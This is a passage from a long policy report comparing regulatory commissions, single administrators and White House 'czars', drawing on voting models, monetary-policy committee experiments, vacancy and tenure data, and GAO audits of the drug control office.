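More review also takes time and staff. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees and weighed the gains from each extra evaluation against its cost. Engineers can prove that unreliable parts can form a perfectly reliable system, but Sah (1991) pointed out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that the proof requires infinitely many parts, which to an economist means infinite cost.

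### When products go ahead unless the body votes to stop them

In these examples, nothing goes on sale without approval. Drugs and nuclear reactors work that way in the United States, but companies can release most software without approval, and a regulator must act to stop it. Requiring two reviewers to agree is strict under licensing, but it is lenient when they must agree to block a product, because they then stop only 64% of bad products.

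The default hardly matters for a full commission that decides by simple majority, but it matters a great deal once seats are empty. Five members who each judge 80% of products correctly will reach the right result about 94% of the time, whether they are voting to approve a product or to stop it. The table assumes a law that requires three votes to act, however many members are in office.

| Members in office | Good products on the market, license required | Bad products on the market, license required | Good products on the market, no license | Bad products on the market, no license |
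|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 82% | 3% | 97% | 18% |
| 3 | 51% | 1% | 99% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under licensing, vacancies hurt the industry, giving it a reason to press the president and the Senate to fill the seats. Without licensing, vacancies help careless companies, and nobody with much money at stake is likely to complain. The table also makes the system without licenses look better than it is, because it is based on the commission examining every product. A company that needs a license must bring its evidence to the regulator, but a regulator that can only stop products must first find out which ones to examine.

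### Speed and responsibility

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single decider in *Federalist 70*, an essay of March 1788 defending the proposed presidency. He thought an energetic executive needed unity, duration, adequate support and "competent powers". A single person, he wrote, acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group, and each added member reduces those qualities.

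Hamilton had the president in mind, and his argument is weaker when applied to lower posts. A single administrator at the head of an agency has everything on Hamilton's list of four except duration, while a White House coordinator has little besides unity. A coordinator can reach the president quickly, which matters most when the delay comes from a dispute that only the president can settle.

His other argument was that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" (*Federalist 70*), because each can blame the others. Brownlow made the same objection to commissions. But a commission's members vote, and if the votes are public, anyone can see who supported a bad decision, whereas a single administrator's staff usually argue in private. A coordinator can make responsibility harder to trace than either, since the agency signs an order that the coordinator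 shaped, and each can say the decision was the other's.

### Commitment and capture

A company that spends five years building a safety laboratory wants to know whether the rule that justified the investment will still exist when the laboratory opens. A commission can make the rule more likely to last if its members serve long, staggered terms. With five seats and one term ending each year, a new president cannot appoint a majority until the third year. A single administrator can change the policy as soon as the Senate confirms him, and a White House coordinator can do so the day the president hires him.

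Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when power over appointments is more centralized, partly because a very able person at the top improves many appointments. A poor one presumably makes many worse. Commissions with staggered terms have the advantage of spreading appointments over more than one president. Presidents can now probably dismiss most commissioners at will, so much of that advantage has gone, except at the Federal Reserve.

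A commission's stability is also a drawback when the technology changes faster than the membership, because protecting a testing rule from political swings makes it harder to correct. Commitment is therefore more useful for a lasting goal, such as a limit on acceptable risk, than for a particular test that the next generation of products may make meaningless.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. A company has to win over only one person if a single administrator regulates it, but several if a commission does. If each official independently has a 20% chance of capture, the industry controls a single administrator 20% of the time but a majority of five commissioners only about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is again a problem, because commissioners hear from the same lobbyists, depend on the same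 companies for technical information and may hope for jobs in the same industry. Vacancies make capture easier when the industry only wants to prevent action. If the law requires three votes and only three members are in office, capturing any one of them is enough to block action, and on the same assumptions the chance that at least one is captured is 49%.

A commission that covers a single industry is probably more exposed to industry influence than one with a broad remit, because its members spend all their time with a few companies. A White House coordinator usually does not stay long enough to form such ties, but companies can appeal directly to the president, and the coordinator has no independent power to resist. The models cannot show which danger is greater, because that depends on how lobbyists and officials behave.

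### How a coordinator bargains without formal power

A coordinator can solve some problems between agencies without having power over them. If two agencies each want companies to report accidents, and neither cares much which form the companies use, the agencies only need someone to pick one. A coordinator can do that by calling a meeting, and both agencies will adopt the form because a common one is better for each of them than two.

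Coordinators run into trouble when agencies want different things. An agency that dislikes a coordinator's plan should comply if q × D is greater than C, where C is its loss from complying, D is its loss from a public defeat, and q is the probability that the president will back the coordinator. If the agency would lose 10 units by complying and 30 in a defeat, it gives way only when it thinks that probability is more than one third. A coordinator can therefore lose influence without any change in the law if the president becomes interested in something else and q falls.

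Agencies also answer to Congress. A modern essay on public administration, also titled *Federalist No. 70*, argues that American administration was already moving far from Hamilton's ideal by the early nineteenth century, and that Congress substantially controls it through legislation, money and confirmations. Suppose a committee likes the agency's existing program and would impose a further penalty of 8 on the agency for changing course. The agency would then give way only if it thought the president would back the coordinator at least 60% of the time. The coordinator has nothing to offer the committee, at least in law.

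Formal powers reduce this dependence on the president's attention. A coordinator can use budget certification, for example, without first meeting the president. The agency may still ignore the finding, but it then has to defend its figures to the White House budget office and to Congress. *Slaughter* gave coordinators leverage over commissioners, which may produce faster agreement. But the threat of dismissal also gives commissioners a reason to copy the president more often, which makes their judgment less useful in the voting model.

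### The interest-rate experiments

While vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, Alan Blinder found the rate-setting committee slow and inclined to compromise. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan 2000, published in a journal in 2005) later tested whether groups are slower than individuals and whether they decide better. The subjects, mostly Princeton undergraduates, played each game both alone and in groups of five.

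In one game, which involved no economics, a computer drew balls from an "urn" that began half blue and half red. At some point in the first ten draws the mix changed to 70% of one color, and the players had to say which color. They began each round with 40 points, earned 60 for a correct answer and lost a point for every draw between the change and their guess. Groups scored 86.8 on average and individuals 83.7. Groups named the right color 89.3% of the time, and individuals 84.3%.

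In the other game, the students set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 "quarters", aiming to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At a random moment in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently, and the players had to detect this from figures full of random noise. To discourage fiddling, they lost 10 points in each quarter in which they changed the rate. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. The groups' results were also much steadier, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.7 against 10.1. Individuals first moved the rate in the wrong direction about 16% of the time, compared with under 10% for groups.

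Blinder and Morgan were surprised that groups were no slower than individuals in either game, though they measured speed by how much data players used, not by minutes. In the interest-rate game, groups reacted after 2.3 quarters of figures and individuals after 2.45, a difference too small to be meaningful. In the urn game, Blinder and Morgan were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock, but they did not measure it. Requiring unanimity made no difference to the scores. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually went along immediately, so the groups evidently did some of the copying that worries theorists and still outscored individuals.

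In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) tested whether groups need a leader. At Berkeley, 252 students played the same interest-rate game in groups of four or eight. In about half the sessions, the student with the best individual score became the leader, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1, and both waited about 3.3 quarters before acting. After an adjustment for ability, groups of eight scored 1.3 points higher than groups of four, perhaps because they changed rates less often. Groups with leaders did no better than groups without, even though the leaders had scored almost 11 points more than their teammates when playing alone.

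Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot worked at the Bank of England, where interest-rate decisions had passed from one politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, to a committee in 1997. In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), 170 students at the London School of Economics played a similar game in 34 committees of five. The computer applied the median of the five votes, so members did not have to agree. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41.

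That gap cannot be compared directly with Blinder and Morgan's, which looks far smaller, because the scoring here penalized each missed target four times as heavily. The 41 also includes the first rounds, when the students were still learning. Individuals averaged 51 in the last four rounds, after they had played in committees, which is the fairer comparison. Part of the committees' advantage came from outvoting poor players, and Lombardelli and colleagues credited the rest to members learning from one another's votes. Committees did no better when members could talk, scoring 67 with discussion and 69 without.

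| Experiment | Players | Group size | Alone | In a group | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, urn game | 100 students | 5 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 draws alone, 6.6 in a group |
| Princeton, interest rates | 100 students | 5 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 quarters alone, 2.3 in a group |
| Berkeley, interest rates | 252 students | 4 or 8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | About 3.3 quarters for both |
| London, interest rates | 170 students | 5 | 41 (51 in the last four rounds) | 68 | Not tested |

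### What carries over to regulators

The finding most likely to carry over to regulators is that groups make fewer very bad decisions than individuals. It appeared in experiments at Princeton and in London, and the reason, that members can outvote a colleague who has misread the data, does not depend on the members being students. Some regulatory work is also close to the experimental game. A commission judging from noisy incident reports whether a product has developed a fault is looking for a change in the data, as the students were.

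But most of these comparisons are between a group and its average member, and a president choosing a single administrator can choose someone better than average. In London, committees did about as well as their best player, judged by the final rounds, and better than everyone else. At Berkeley, weaker players gained more from group play than stronger ones. So the case for a commission is strong if nobody can identify the best candidate beforehand, and weaker otherwise. Senators at a confirmation hearing have no equivalent of the experimenters' test, which ranked the players within half an hour.

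The students also saw their scores, while regulators seldom learn how well they decided. A wrongly approved product may cause an accident that regulators can learn from, but when a regulator wrongly refuses a product, the public never sees what it lost. Every student in a group earned money from the same score, whereas members of a real commission may want different results because presidents pick them from two parties. Blinder and Morgan cited shared goals and the absence of crises as reasons to be careful with their finding about leaders.

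Real chairs can be far more powerful than the student leaders. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, had about as much influence on its interest-rate decisions as all his colleagues combined. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of the Fed's interest-rate committee, also explains that a body that decides by consensus or under a dominant chair reports one view even when its members are divided. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a five-member commission holds five opinions or follows one member's.

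The results on speed apply poorly to regulators. In the game, the next quarter's figures arrived only after the group had decided, so players lost nothing by arguing for an hour. A company keeps selling its product while commissioners argue about it. Measured rulemaking times are better evidence on speed than any laboratory lag. The game also had no empty seats, no president who could dismiss a player, and no company trying to conceal the data.

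The experiments provide little evidence about coordinators, because no player had to persuade an agency with its own budget and its own supporters in Congress. The London committees did as well when members watched each other's votes as when they talked, so a single administrator might gain some of a commission's advantage by collecting separate written judgments from several experts before deciding. But the administrator could still ignore the experts, and a good part of the benefit in the laboratory came from the fact that a player who was badly wrong could not ignore the others.

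## What statistics on agencies show about turnover, independence and speed

Unlike the students in those experiments, real regulators have to wait for the Senate to confirm their colleagues, who sometimes leave early for better-paid jobs. Scholars have measured how long commissioners serve, how often their seats sit empty and how much freedom the law gives each agency. They know much less about coordinators, partly because they disagree on who counts as one.

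### How many coordinators there have been

Estimates of how many czars President Obama appointed run from three to 45. The highest figure comes from Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group, which in 2011 also listed 18 planned or unfilled posts. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, thought the count was inflated. The list included Valerie Jarrett, one of the president's many special advisers, and Ray Mabus, the secretary of the Navy, whom the Senate had confirmed.

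Two years earlier, the Fox News host Glenn Beck had published a list of 32 czars, which Henig (2009) examined for FactCheck.org in *Czar Search*. The Senate had confirmed nine of them. Departments and agencies had chosen eight others, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's adviser on the Great Lakes. Earlier administrations had created seven of the remaining posts. That left eight that were new, unconfirmed and filled by Obama himself. Counting only the posts whose holders reporters called czars, Henig found 32 under Obama and 35 under George W. Bush.

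In *The President's Czars*, the political scientists Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell examined the posts from 1919 to 2011 using a test that did not depend on headlines, and excluded people who only gave advice. According to *All the President's Czars*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, they define a czar as an executive official whom the Senate has not confirmed and who has "final decision-making authority" over policies, budgets or rules. A confirmed officer can also qualify if the president adds duties that no statute provides for. By this test, Presidents Ford and Carter had no czars. A Hoover Institution review lists three under Reagan, two each under George H.W. Bush and Clinton, eight under George W. Bush and 20 under Obama.

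In *Q&A on the News* (Johnston, 2014), Justin Vaughn, another political scientist, counted only three of Obama's appointees as czars: Nancy-Ann DeParle (health care), Carol Browner (energy and climate) and Adolfo Carrión (urban affairs). He thought only DeParle had the authority the word "czar" suggests.

| Who qualifies | Obama | George W. Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial Watch's list, including confirmed officials and special advisers | 45 | Not counted |
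| Anyone reporters called a czar | 32 | 35 |
| Unconfirmed officials with real power, by Sollenberger and Rozell's test | 20 | 8 |
| Presidential appointees in new, unconfirmed posts on Beck's list | 8 | Not counted |
| Policy czars, in Vaughn's judgment | 3 | Not counted |

The counts stop at different dates, but that does not explain most of the spread. Even which president had more czars depends on the definition. Bush had slightly more than Obama if a czar is anyone the press called one, but Obama had more than twice as many as Bush under Sollenberger and Rozell's definition. Applying their definition also takes a lot of judgment, because a White House coordinator has no legal power to make final decisions and the researcher has to work out who made them in practice. The Hoover review describes the definition more loosely than *Law & Liberty* does, as also covering officials who coordinate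 policy, which would include many more people.

Counts are more useful for showing when presidents appoint coordinators. *Counting the Czars*, a Stanford honors thesis (Weller 2017), examined a century of foreign-policy appointments and found little evidence that presidents make more of them when the other party controls the Senate. Fighting several wars at once, as in the Second World War and after the September 11 attacks, best explained the number of appointments. A president's management style may also have mattered. One student's thesis on one field is thin evidence, but it fits the pattern of presidents naming coordinators when conditions are already bad.

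Nobody appears to have published an average length of service for coordinators, but the dates of individual appointments suggest it is short. Nine people directed the White House office on AIDS policy between 1993 and 2016, most of them for one to three years. Browner and DeParle both left their coordinating posts in 2011 after about two years, and Steven Rattner, who led the Obama administration's auto task force, left within months. Because these are prominent cases and not a sample, about two years is a rough guess at the typical length of service.

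The counts also don't measure whether coordinators succeeded. Vaughn and Villalobos (2012), in *The Policy Czar Debate*, called the record of Obama's czars "a mixed bag" and concluded that their political and organizational costs had exceeded their benefits. They were judging a handful of cases in a single administration, and the costs they had in mind included public resistance to czars.

### How long commissioners stay

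The evidence on commissions is much better. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, assembled the service records of 684 people on eleven major commissions, from each body's founding onward. Associate commissioners, meaning the voting members other than the chair, stayed 6.0 years on average if they served in the 1980s. That average fell each decade, reaching 3.9 years in the 2010s. Chairs showed no similar decline.

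Feinstein and Zaring suspect that associate commissioners leave sooner because the job has become less interesting. On the Hoover Commission's advice, President Truman put chairs in charge of running many commissions in the early 1950s, and President Kennedy continued the change. A chair now typically hires the staff, divides the budget and decides what comes to a vote. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career staff from talking to the other commissioners without permission. A 1976 law on open meetings unintentionally had a similar effect, because it requires commissioners to deliberate in public but lets a single commissioner talk privately with staff. A chair therefore finds it easier to consult employees than colleagues.

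If Feinstein and Zaring are right, the voting models in the last section make modern commissions look better than they are, because five members who depend on a chair's staff for their information do not make five independent judgments. But the evidence for this explanation is that two trends happened at about the same time. Commissions also became more partisan over those decades, which could have driven members out regardless of the chair's powers.

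The cause of the decline is uncertain, but shorter stays mean more frequent vacancies. A commission with four associate seats loses an associate about every 18 months if the average stay is six years, and about once a year if it is 3.9 years. Staggered terms are supposed to spread appointments across presidencies, but members who leave early give the sitting president more seats to fill. Federal Trade Commission terms run for seven years, so a typical associate who stayed 3.9 years would serve only a little over half a term.

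Associates seem to last about twice as long as White House coordinators, and they do not all leave at once. When a coordinator goes, there may be no one left who remembers why a decision was made.

### Empty seats

Replacing a commissioner takes longer than replacing most other officials. *Staffing federal agencies*, by Stanford law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell and published by Brookings, covers 13,961 nominations to federal agencies from the start of Reagan's presidency to the end of Obama's. O'Connell recorded whether the Senate confirmed each nominee and, if so, how many days that took.

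| Type of post | Nominations that failed | Average days to confirm the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commissions and boards | 32% | 98 |
| Executive agencies outside the departments | 20% | 75 |
| Main posts in cabinet departments | 19% | 77 |
| White House agencies | 20% | 80 |
| Cabinet and military secretaries | 6% | 23 |

A statutory coordinator such as the drug director belongs in the category of White House agencies, along with the Office of Management and Budget. Congress therefore seems to confirm statutory coordinators about as readily as the heads of ordinary agencies.

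O'Connell counted nominations rather than people, which probably makes commissions look somewhat worse. Presidents sometimes nominate one person twice at the same time, once for the end of a departing member's term and once for the next full term. If the Senate ignores that nominee, both nominations count as failures. The Senate also returns nominations at certain recesses, and each returned nomination counts as a failure even if the nominee is later renominated and confirmed. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole gap of twelve percentage points, and they cannot explain the longer waits.

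The average wait also lengthened, from 60 days under Reagan to 122 under Obama. In November 2013 Senate Democrats changed the rules so that a simple majority could move a nomination to a vote. Senators in the minority could no longer block nominees, but they could still delay them. The average delay for agency nominees then rose from 95 days for those submitted in 2013 to 150 for those submitted in 2014.

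A vacancy does more damage at a commission than at an agency with one head. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, an acting official can normally run an executive agency for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies* (2026) notes that no temporary officials fill empty seats on boards and commissions. President Trump nevertheless named acting officials in 2025 at two small foreign-aid foundations that the act does not cover, according to O'Connell (2025). The White House claimed an inherent constitutional power to do so, but O'Connell expected the courts to reject the claim outside a genuine emergency.

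Some commissions have a holdover provision, which lets members stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives. *No vacancy* (Madonna and Ostrander, 2016) compared major commissions with and without such provisions. Commissions with the provisions had fewer completely empty seats, and the Senate confirmed their nominees faster. A senator who wants to keep a seat empty gains less from delay when the old member stays in it.

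The number of empty seats and expired terms on federal boards can vary widely. At the end of the 2009–2010 Congress, the Congressional Research Service counted 10 empty seats out of 148 (7%) on 33 boards, with 24 members serving past their terms. In the Congress that began in 2019, the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors federal appointments, counted 45 empty seats out of 179 (25%). Another 40 members were serving on terms that had expired almost four years earlier on average, and five boards lacked a quorum. The two counts cover different sets of boards, which may explain some of the increase.

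Vacancies in the departments are at least as common. In April 2019, 64% of 301 Senate-confirmed posts in cabinet departments had a confirmed official, 13% had an acting one, and 23% had neither. In the last group, lower-ranking officials were presumably doing the work under delegated authority. O'Connell puts the share of Senate-confirmed posts without a confirmed occupant at about 20% across several earlier periods. The Center for Presidential Transition (2024) found 83 posts that were vacant at least half the time between January 2009 and January 2023. O'Connell points out that most of this research leaves out commissions.

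If every post is empty a fifth of the time and vacancies are independent, a single-head agency lacks a confirmed leader 20% of the time. A five-member commission with a quorum of three falls short of it only about 6% of the time, although all five seats are full only a third of the time. Having several members protects well against chance vacancies but poorly against a president who wants the seats empty, because then the vacancies all have the same cause.

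Presidents sometimes prefer to leave posts empty. *Control without Confirmation* covers 15 departments from 1977 to 2016 and treats leaving a job open, or filling it temporarily, as the president's choice. According to O'Connell's review of the same research, presidents who wanted an agency to do less were more likely to leave its powerful posts empty, though this pattern appeared only before the 1998 act. Presidents who wanted an agency to do more were more likely to put an interim appointee in such a post.

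It is harder to establish whether vacancies make agencies perform worse. Federal executives whose agencies had persistent vacancies rated their performance lower, but a failing agency may also struggle to attract a leader. One review of 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014 found that vacancies or slow appointments played a part in eight. Leaders do not always notice the harm. In a GAO survey of offices of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, all but one of the acting heads said that having an acting leader made no difference to the work, but a quarter of their employees said it did harm.

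### Measuring independence

A commission can be fully staffed and still do whatever the White House wants, so scholars have tried to measure independence separately. The simplest measure is how long agencies survive. David Lewis, a political scientist, tracked the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by the end of that period. Agencies that Congress had insulated from the president, for example with fixed terms for their leaders or a place outside the cabinet departments, tended to last longer.

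Jennifer Selin built a finer measure of independence in 2015 by scoring 321 federal agencies on 50 features of their legal structure. She found two separate dimensions. One is the independence of an agency's leaders, which depends partly on limits on whom the president may appoint. The other is the independence of its decisions, which depends on how far politicians can review them before they take effect. An agency may rate high on the first and low on the second, for example if its members have fixed terms but must send their budget requests through the White House. The old division between "independent" and "executive" agencies does not capture this difference.

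Selin's scores come from statutes, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* any index that still counts removal protection will overstate how independent the commissions are. The White House has also widened its review of their regulations since 2025, which has lowered their independence on the second dimension.

Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen tried to observe political control in what agencies do rather than in what the law says, by looking at which congressional districts get federal money. This approach suits agencies that hand out grants better than regulatory commissions, which mostly write rules and bring cases.

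*Slaughter* left party-balance rules in place, at least formally, and the Revolving Door Project found them at 30 of the agencies it followed. Presidents could undermine these rules by filling the other party's seats with members who secretly agree with them. In an earlier study, Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found that this has become harder because polarization has left fewer such people to choose from, and that opposing members now hold views far from the president's.

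The same polarization can keep a commission from correcting its mistakes. Feinstein and Zaring describe commissions that used to deliberate and now split along party lines. The parties' mistakes can cancel out, as in the voting model, only if some members are willing to change sides. If three members of the president's party always vote together, the other two can publish dissents but cannot outvote them when they are wrong.

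### How long rules take

Comparing the speed of different types of agency would be most valuable for rulemaking, but good comparisons are lacking. In a 2009 report, GAO followed 16 federal rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Sixteen rules are too few to compare types of agency, but they give a rough idea of how long rulemaking takes.

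Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a large set of rules issued between 1983 and 2006 to test the common complaint that hearings, economic analyses and court challenges have made rulemaking hopelessly slow. They found that procedural requirements did not, in general, seriously hold agencies back. They did not test whether it matters if one person or five lead an agency.

A difference in procedure complicates direct comparisons of speed between commissions and single administrators. For decades the White House reviewed major rules from executive agencies but not, for the most part, rules from independent commissions, so if commissions finished sooner, it might only be because they skipped that review. Measuring from the date an agency publishes its proposal also leaves out the time the staff spent drafting it, when some of the bargaining between a commission's members happens.

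Vacancies may slow rulemaking under either design. O'Connell cites research that links gaps in leadership to fewer rules, though it does not establish that the gaps were the cause. Agencies also propose fewer regulations in a new president's first year, while the new team is arriving. Feinstein and Zaring expect shorter tenures to discourage commissions from writing rules at all, since a member who plans to leave in two years has little reason to start a project that takes four.

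### Why raw differences between designs mislead

Congress tends to choose a commission when it distrusts the president, or when two organized sides, such as employers and unions, would each fear an administrator friendly to the other. Subjects this contested would produce slow confirmations and long fights over rules under any structure.

An invented example shows how much subject matter can distort comparisons of speed. Suppose a rule on a bitterly disputed subject takes four years and a rule on an uncontroversial one takes two, regardless of who runs the agency. If three-quarters of commissions' rules concern disputed subjects but only a quarter of single administrators' rules do, commissions will average three and a half years per rule and single administrators two and a half. Commissions would appear a year slower even though their design had no effect.

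Researchers can adjust for subject matter, but only for the features they can measure. Comparisons of nomination delays have the same problem. O'Connell cites a study of nominations from 1987 to 2012 which found that senators use delay to shield agencies they favor from the president. The 98 days for commissions may therefore depend as much on how strongly senators feel about labor law or broadcasting as on the number of seats.

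This objection weakens the turnover findings least, because Feinstein and Zaring compared the same commissions over time. The average stay of associates fell by a third while their fixed terms stayed much the same, so long terms in a statute do not guarantee long service. The comparison with coordinators is rougher, but a difference of about two to one and overlapping membership favor commissions on continuity. These figures do not show whether commissioners outlast single administrators. They also all predate *Slaughter*, and a president who fires members at will could shorten the average stay further.

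Lewis found that insulated agencies last, but this doesn't show that insulation preserves them. Congress may protect an agency from the president because it values the program, and then keep protecting it with money and votes. There is stronger evidence that formal independence is unstable. Chairs gained power over their colleagues within the existing structure, and one court ruling then removed the protection that many of the scores depended on. A design that relied on several safeguards, such as fixed funding, a quorum rule and terms of office, would have lost less independence.

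Commission seats take about three weeks longer to fill than posts in executive agencies, and more of the nominations fail. These data don't show that commissions regulate more slowly once they have their members. If a typical rule takes close to four years, even an agency design that halved that time would be too slow for the fastest-changing products. A regulator of such products needs powers it can use without writing a new rule each time, such as subpoenas and recalls.

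## What auditors found about the drug and cyber offices

The drug and cyber coordinators have left a much fuller record than most of the czars in those counts. Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988 and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. Both are in the Executive Office of the President, and each has a director whom the Senate confirms and the president can fire at any time. GAO has audited both repeatedly because Congress gave them written duties that an auditor can check. The main legal difference is that the drug director can formally reject another agency's budget request, while the cyber director can only comment on it.

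### Budget certification step by step

The drug director writes a national strategy and tries to get more than a dozen agencies to follow it, without commanding any of them. Budget certification gives the director a formal say in how much money they request. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* lays down this sequence:

1. By July 1, the director sends each agency recommendations for its next budget and for the four after that.
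2. When an agency sends its drug budget request up to its own superiors, it must send the director a copy. This happens before anything reaches the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.
3. The director compares the request with the strategy. If it is adequate, the director confirms this in writing. If it is inadequate, the director writes back with the funding levels and specific projects that would make it adequate.
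4. The agency head must put those levels and projects into the agency's submission to OMB. An attached statement explains what the change would do to the agency's other work, and Congress later receives a copy.
5. The director checks the submission and tells the relevant committees of Congress either that it includes enough money or that the director "decertifies" it.

OMB and the president then decide what to ask Congress for. Suppose an agency wants $100 million for drug work, the director says the strategy needs $130 million, and the agency submits $130 million. The director certifies the submission, but OMB cuts it to $105 million in the president's budget. Everyone has followed the law, yet the budget includes only $5 million of the $30 million increase the director sought. OMB must also agree to the format of the agencies' requests.

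Under the test, the director must refuse requests that are too small to meet the strategy's goals, but has no matching duty to refuse requests that are too large. A coordinator with this power will tend to push spending up, which may suit an underfunded problem but gives the director little help in closing a program that does not work.

The director has stronger powers over money that Congress has already appropriated. An agency that wants to move more than $5 million, or more than 10% of a drug program's funds, needs the director's approval before it can ask Congress. If the director doesn't respond within 30 days, the request counts as approved, and the agency head can appeal a refusal to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *War on Drugs* (2009) also describes fund control notices, which let the director dictate when an agency spends its drug money and on which activities.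 These are among the few binding orders that any federal coordinator can give.

### The 1997 dispute with the Pentagon

Barry McCaffrey, a retired general, ran the drug office under President Clinton. On November 6, 1997, he wrote to Defense Secretary William Cohen that the $809 million for drug control in the Pentagon's fiscal 1999 budget was inadequate, and that the Pentagon needed another $141 million for Latin America and the Mexican border, according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997). The increases he wanted included $30 million for the National Guard's anti-drug work, $24 million to train Mexican officials, and at least $12 million to intercept smugglers in the Caribbean, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon’s Effort in Fight*. He asserted that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's spending on drugs. But in 1999 GAO described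 the 1988 act as granting a power to certify in writing that a budget was adequate, which is much weaker than a power to direct spending.

Cohen refused the next day. Aldinger (1997), in *Pentagon rejects demand to boost Anti-Drug budget*, reported for Reuters that Cohen called the demand "excessive", and the two sides had already argued about it in meetings for six months. So meetings, the ordinary method of coordination, had failed before McCaffrey used his formal power.

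No department had lost its certification in the office's nine years. *Drug Control Chief Won't Let Pentagon Just Say No*, a press report reprinted by the Media Awareness Project, explained that the drug director's refusal to certify the Pentagon's drug budget left Clinton and his budget advisers to choose between the director's authority and the defense secretary's judgment. Clinton's budget for fiscal 1999 gave the Pentagon's drug work part of the increase.

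McCaffrey won some money by going public after he had lost the argument in private, so the power was worth something. But the sum in dispute was about 0.05 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and getting part of it took a well-known general with a seat in the cabinet and a decision at the White House. A less prominent director would probably have done worse. An official in the drug office told the *Los Angeles Times* that the aim was to show the director was serious, but a director can do that only a few times.

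### Missing and incomplete strategies

To certify budgets, the office also needs a strategy to judge them against. GAO found that the office issued none for 2017 or 2018, although the law required one each year. Without one, it could not certify budgets as the statute prescribes, so its main formal power partly lapsed during the worst drug epidemic in the country's history.

The drug office published a 23-page strategy in January 2019. GAO's *Drug Policy* (2019) reported that the strategy lacked information the law requires, such as specific targets, and a GAO official told a House committee that it had no system for measuring performance. GAO's *Drug Control* concluded that the office had not fully met the legal requirements in any of the three years GAO examined. The next administration's 2022 strategy was better. GAO's *Drug Control* (2022) found that it fully met some requirements, but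 that the office still needed a plan for evaluating performance.

GAO had raised a different problem a decade earlier. The 2010 strategy had seven targets, including a 15% cut in drug deaths by 2015. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2015) reported that by March 2013 the office and its partner agencies had made no progress toward most of them. The 2010 strategy was arguably the better one, since its targets let auditors see that it was failing.

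The missing documents reflect worse on the drug office than the missed targets do. Drug use depends on many things that no official controls, but the office alone is responsible for writing the strategy.

In 2011 GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* reported that agencies thought the office's budget process was useful for identifying priorities. But some said its guidance and written reviews arrived too late to affect their first budget drafts, when officials settle most of the numbers. The office promised to send them earlier. An agency can accept late advice only by reopening a budget its own chiefs have approved, so even a cooperative agency resists.

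### Leadership of the drug office

The office has also gone long periods without a confirmed director. It had none for the two years before the Senate confirmed Jim Carroll in January 2019, for about nine months in 2021 before Rahul Gupta took over, or for about a year until the Senate confirmed Sara Carter in January 2026. *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021), a report for Congress, overstates the first gap, putting it at more than four years from January 2017. The post lacked a confirmed director for roughly 45 of the 119 months between January 2017 and December 2026, or 38% of the time. O'Connell's figure for Senate-confirmed posts in general was about 20%.

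The first of these gaps almost exactly matches the years without a strategy. The vacancy probably contributed, but the whole administration was also slow to settle its drug policy, and the director's absence may have been a result of that slowness. The office had already lost standing by then. Its director sat in the president's cabinet from 1993 to 2009 but has not since, although the law still gives the post the rank of a department head. Sacco and Finklea suggested that senators consider how far the office can guide policy from outside the cabinet.

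### Overdose deaths as a measure of the drug office

Congress created the office to reduce drug use and its consequences, so overdose deaths are the obvious test, and they look terrible for most of the office's history. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) put the rate at about 6 deaths per 100,000 people in 1999 and about 32 at its peak. Figures from before 1999 are not comparable, because a change in how officials coded deaths raised the count. Deaths reached 112,418 in the 12 months to August 2023, then fell faster than ever before, by 40%, to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026.

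EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026) gives provisional calendar-year totals of 81,313 deaths for 2024 and 69,973 for 2025. After the steepest fall on record, the 2025 total is about the same as the total for 2017, when the drug office had no director and no strategy. GAO described the 2017 total at the time as the highest ever.

The White House's *President Trump's Relentless Strategy Is Dismantling Fentanyl Networks and Saving Lives* (2026) attributes the fall in overdose deaths to border security and pressure on traffickers and foreign suppliers. It reports that deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs fell from 48,913 in 2024 to 38,084 in 2025. In November 2026 Carter, the drug director, celebrated 18 months of decline under Trump. NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) responded that deaths had been falling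 for at least 39 months. The figures above support NPR on timing, since the 2024 total was already 31,000 below the peak, a drop equal to about two-thirds of the whole fall to April 2026.

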